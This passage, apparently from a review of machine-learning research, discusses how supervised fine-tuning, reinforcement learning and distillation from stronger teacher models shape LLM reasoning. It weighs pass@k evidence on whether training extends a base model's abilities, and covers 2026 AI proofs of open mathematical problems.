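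Llama did as well after learning from solutions that all ended in a wrong answer as it did after learning from correct ones. A solution with a wrong answer can still show how to notice that a total is too high and try other numbers. Reinforcement learning then teaches the model to reach the target, because only attempts that do so earn reward. The fishing robot similarly benefited from regular human movements that it could not reproduce exactly.

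The reasoning habits shown in the examples mattered more than the examples' length. When Gandhi and colleagues replaced the reasoning with an empty space or with meaningless filler of the same length, Llama stayed at 30–35%. Empty examples harmed Qwen, which stopped using the good habits it already had.

This method may work better on Countdown than on other tasks, because almost any Countdown solution requires trying combinations and rejecting them. Wrong examples would presumably do more harm if their errors were false facts, or if reinforcement learning had no reliable reward to correct them. But Gandhi and colleagues found a similar benefit from more general material. After further training on mathematical web pages rewritten to keep their natural checking and backtracking, Llama matched Qwen on Countdown. Pages with few of these behaviors, rewritten in the same format, brought little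 improvement.

### High scores before practice can mislead

If habits matter more than correct answers, a model's score after fine-tuning may be a poor predictor of how much it will gain from reinforcement learning. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) tested this by fine-tuning hundreds of models in different ways before reinforcement learning. For one Llama model, the score after fine-tuning explained only 43% of the variation in the final score.

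Repetition was one cause. Going through the same examples eight times instead of twice raised the score after fine-tuning but clearly lowered it after reinforcement learning. Still, in most of the experiments, two passes through half of the examples worked better than one pass through all of them, both before and after reinforcement learning.

Selecting the shortest solutions also raised the score quickly but led to a poorer final result. Short solutions are closer to what the model would write, so it learns them easily. They probably also contain less of the checking and backtracking that Gandhi and colleagues found useful.

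Kang and colleagues found two better predictors of the final result. The first is how well the fine-tuned model predicts unseen worked solutions. These predictions get worse as the model starts to memorise its examples, even while its test score is still rising. The second is pass@64. Across models fine-tuned on different sets of examples, ranking by pass@64 correlated with the final ranking at 0.94 for Llama and 0.98 for a Mistral model, compared with 0.69 and 0.70 for ranking by the one-attempt score.

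It makes sense that pass@64 works better, since reinforcement learning needs occasional successes to build on. The evidence covers only mathematics. The researchers left a third model family, Qwen3, out of these calculations because its final score hardly depended on the fine-tuning. In one comparison, fine-tuning raised Qwen3's score before reinforcement learning but lowered its final score.

Later experiments also support preserving variety. *PriFT* (2026) compared several kinds of fine-tuning and found that one produced a strong model that improved little with reinforcement learning, especially on pass@16. *Entropy-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning via Adaptive Self-Distillation for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) kept the model from becoming too certain of the demonstrated tokens and raised the average score after reinforcement learning from 53.7% to 58.7%. A survey, *Supervised Fine-Tuning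 for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), concludes that fine-tuning before reinforcement learning helps only under some conditions.

### Does practice stay within the base model's reach?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable at what its base model could already do. They compared trained models with their base models on mathematics, programming and image-based problems. The trained models did better when given few attempts at each problem, but the base models caught up and overtook them when given tens or hundreds.

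The table follows one model, Qwen2.5-7B, during training.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Between steps 150 and 450, the model improved by 16.4 points on the training problems but only 3.2 points on new ones with a single attempt. Over the same period, its pass@256 on new problems fell by 4.4 points.

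Yue and colleagues also compared which problems the models could solve at all. Of the 30 AIME problems, one base model solved 23 and its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved one that the base model had not. A base model can reach the right answer by luck, so the researchers read its solutions to the hardest AIME problems it had solved. They set aside one unclear case, and five of the remaining six had at least one valid line of reasoning.

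They attribute this to the large number of possible texts. A language model needs the habits it learned from human writing to produce anything sensible, but those habits also make it unlikely to produce new kinds of reasoning. By contrast, they found that *distillation*, which fine-tunes a model on a stronger model's solutions, raised pass@k at every number of attempts they tested.

A group that trained a model called ProRL disagreed. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) describes their evidence that much longer training can uncover behaviour that the base model does not produce even under extensive sampling. The same paper explains that pass@k alone cannot settle this, because when a new behaviour appears, nobody can usually tell whether the base model lacked it, produced it very rarely or already had it in its training data.

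The distinction also depends on the number of attempts allowed. A base model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts has only a 2.5% chance of solving it in 256. Training that raises its success rate to 50% would look like a new ability in a test with 256 attempts, but like greater reliability in a test with 100,000. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' result suggests how both sides could be right. An ordinary training run may produce too few successes for a rare method to become common, while a much longer run produces enough.

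The evidence from 2026 mostly favours Yue and colleagues for models trained in the ordinary way. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 published models with their starting models, which could already write long chains of reasoning. Yang divided each gain on a single attempt into three parts: finishing before the length limit, answering correctly once finished, and solving problems the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts. Training can also make a model fail problems it could solve before, so Yang subtracted those that only the starting model solved.

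The third part never exceeded 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of maths and physics problems. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, and about five of them held up on further examination. A later version of ProRL was among the 20, and its whole gain on physics at its training limit came from finishing in time. When Yang let the starting models write much longer answers, they solved most of the problems on which the trained models had done better by finishing.

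Eight attempts is a small number for deciding that a model cannot solve a problem, but so few attempts should make new abilities look more common than they are, which strengthens Yang's finding. However, a test in maths and physics could miss a skill that long training had taught in another area.

Smaller experiments gave similar results. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-14B's score by 2.1 points with one attempt but lowered it with 64 attempts. The paper calls this result decisive, which is too strong for a three-dollar test of one trained model. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) found that the losses are concentrated on problems the base model rarely solves. Keeping the model close to its original behaviour on just those problems preserved the rare solutions. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) analyses a simplified setting where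 different problems share the same strategies. It proves that if each strategy suits only some of the problems, any update that raises pass@1 must make the model worse on at least one problem.

There is also some evidence that reinforcement learning can give a model new abilities. In *KARL* (2026), the best of two attempts by a trained research agent scored higher than the best of 16 by its base model. The paper takes this as evidence of new abilities, but 16 attempts may be too few to show that. In the worked example above, one attempt after training is nearly as good as four before it, yet the trained model still falls behind by the time each model has had ten attempts. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which changed the training objective, gives more direct evidence. Its model solved three problems that neither the base model nor a GRPO-trained model solved in many attempts,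 and both of those models assigned its solutions very low probability. Yue and colleagues had found the opposite with a similar measure, though on only two problems.

Teachers can also help a model reach its first successes. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) used 128 problems that a small model could not solve, with one teacher's solution to each. Fine-tuning on the full solutions raised the model's average score by 3.0 points. Two other methods gave the model the beginning of each solution, had it practise finishing it, and gradually removed this help. They raised its score by 9.0 and 10.5 points. Giving the model part of a solution is much like starting a robot in the middle of a demonstrated task.

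*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a February survey, calls the dispute unresolved and suggests that new behaviour appears mainly on problems just beyond what the base model can do. That still seems right. Ordinary training adds little behaviour that the base model never shows, but none of these studies supports a fixed limit. How much training adds depends on the amount of practice, the training objective and the help the model gets during training.

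### When the teacher is a stronger model

Most worked solutions now come from other language models, and the model that solves problems best is often not the best teacher. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) trained copies of one model on the same questions, with answers from different teachers. The strongest teacher, Kimi-K3, scored 27.0 on the test, but its student scored the lowest of all the students, at 19.7. The best student scored 22.8 after learning from Qwen3.8-2.4T, a middling teacher that scored 23.9.

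Reinforcement learning partly evened out the differences between students of different teachers. Students of Qwen3.8-2.4T and of a third teacher, GLM-5.2, started three points apart and finished with almost the same score on the main test, 24.6 and 24.5. On a related test they remained far apart, at 13.8 and 9.1. A student trained with reinforcement learning but no worked solutions reached only 16.9 on the main test.

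*What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) found the same pattern for agents that work by typing commands into a computer. Each teacher contributed 8,100 recordings from a common set of tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 was the best at the tasks but the worst teacher. All the recordings ended in success, so teachers' failures cannot explain the difference.

One possible reason is that a strong model leaves out too much. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) compared two settings of a teacher that operates websites. The student succeeded on 24.4% of tasks when the teacher could think for longer, and on 41.5% when the teacher thought less. The paper's hypothesis is that the teacher with more time did more of its reasoning out of sight and wrote down only a summary. This would be an imitation gap as described earlier,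 since the student has to copy decisions without seeing what led to them. Incomplete reasoning can also be worse than none, as the researchers found when they altered the reasoning of the teacher that thought less. Its students succeeded on 33.6% of tasks when the reasoning was removed, and on 26.8% when each passage was cut off after 250 characters.

The student also has to be able to use the teacher's way of reasoning. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) tested many pairs of teachers and students and found that very large teachers often did worse than a medium-sized one, and that teachers from unrelated model families also tended to do worse. *TraceForge* (2026) kept a strong model's answers and changed only the reasoning that led to them. The student scored about 59% and 60% on two programming tests when the reasoning was in the style of its own model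 family, but 4% and 7% when the reasoning came from another source. Scores that low suggest that the unfamiliar reasoning disrupted something basic, such as how the student presented its code, so the experiment probably exaggerates how much style usually matters.

These results qualify Yue and colleagues' contrast between distillation and reinforcement learning. A stronger teacher can extend a student's abilities, but only if it writes out its reasoning in a form the student can learn.

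### Proofs that nobody had demonstrated

In 2026, AI systems solved several famous open problems, including the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture (Aaronson, *More podcasts, conversations, talks*, 2026). In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely efficient programs can approximate the best solution to many optimisation problems. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction (Scott Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, October 2026).

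Moshkovitz later gave a three-hour talk on the proof. Earlier attempts had relied on two known ways of encoding information, the Long Code and the Hadamard Code. The talk covered where those attempts had got stuck. The AI discovered a new code based on trees that gets around their limitations.

No one could have given the system a worked solution to this problem, so a system that starts from human writing can clearly go beyond the solutions people have demonstrated. This does not show that reinforcement learning took the model beyond what its base model could do, a claim Yue and colleagues dispute. The base model might have produced the key idea very rarely, and many attempts with a reliable check could then have found it. The idea might also combine pieces already in the literature, or a search method built around the model might be responsible.

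Greater reliability alone could also have made a large difference. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete a proof that needs 100 correct steps in a row about once in 38,000 attempts. If training raises its success rate to 99% per step, it will complete the proof more than a third of the time. On long problems, a model that has only become more reliable can therefore look as though it has gained a new ability. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to give the base model the same tools, checker and number of attempts as the trained model.
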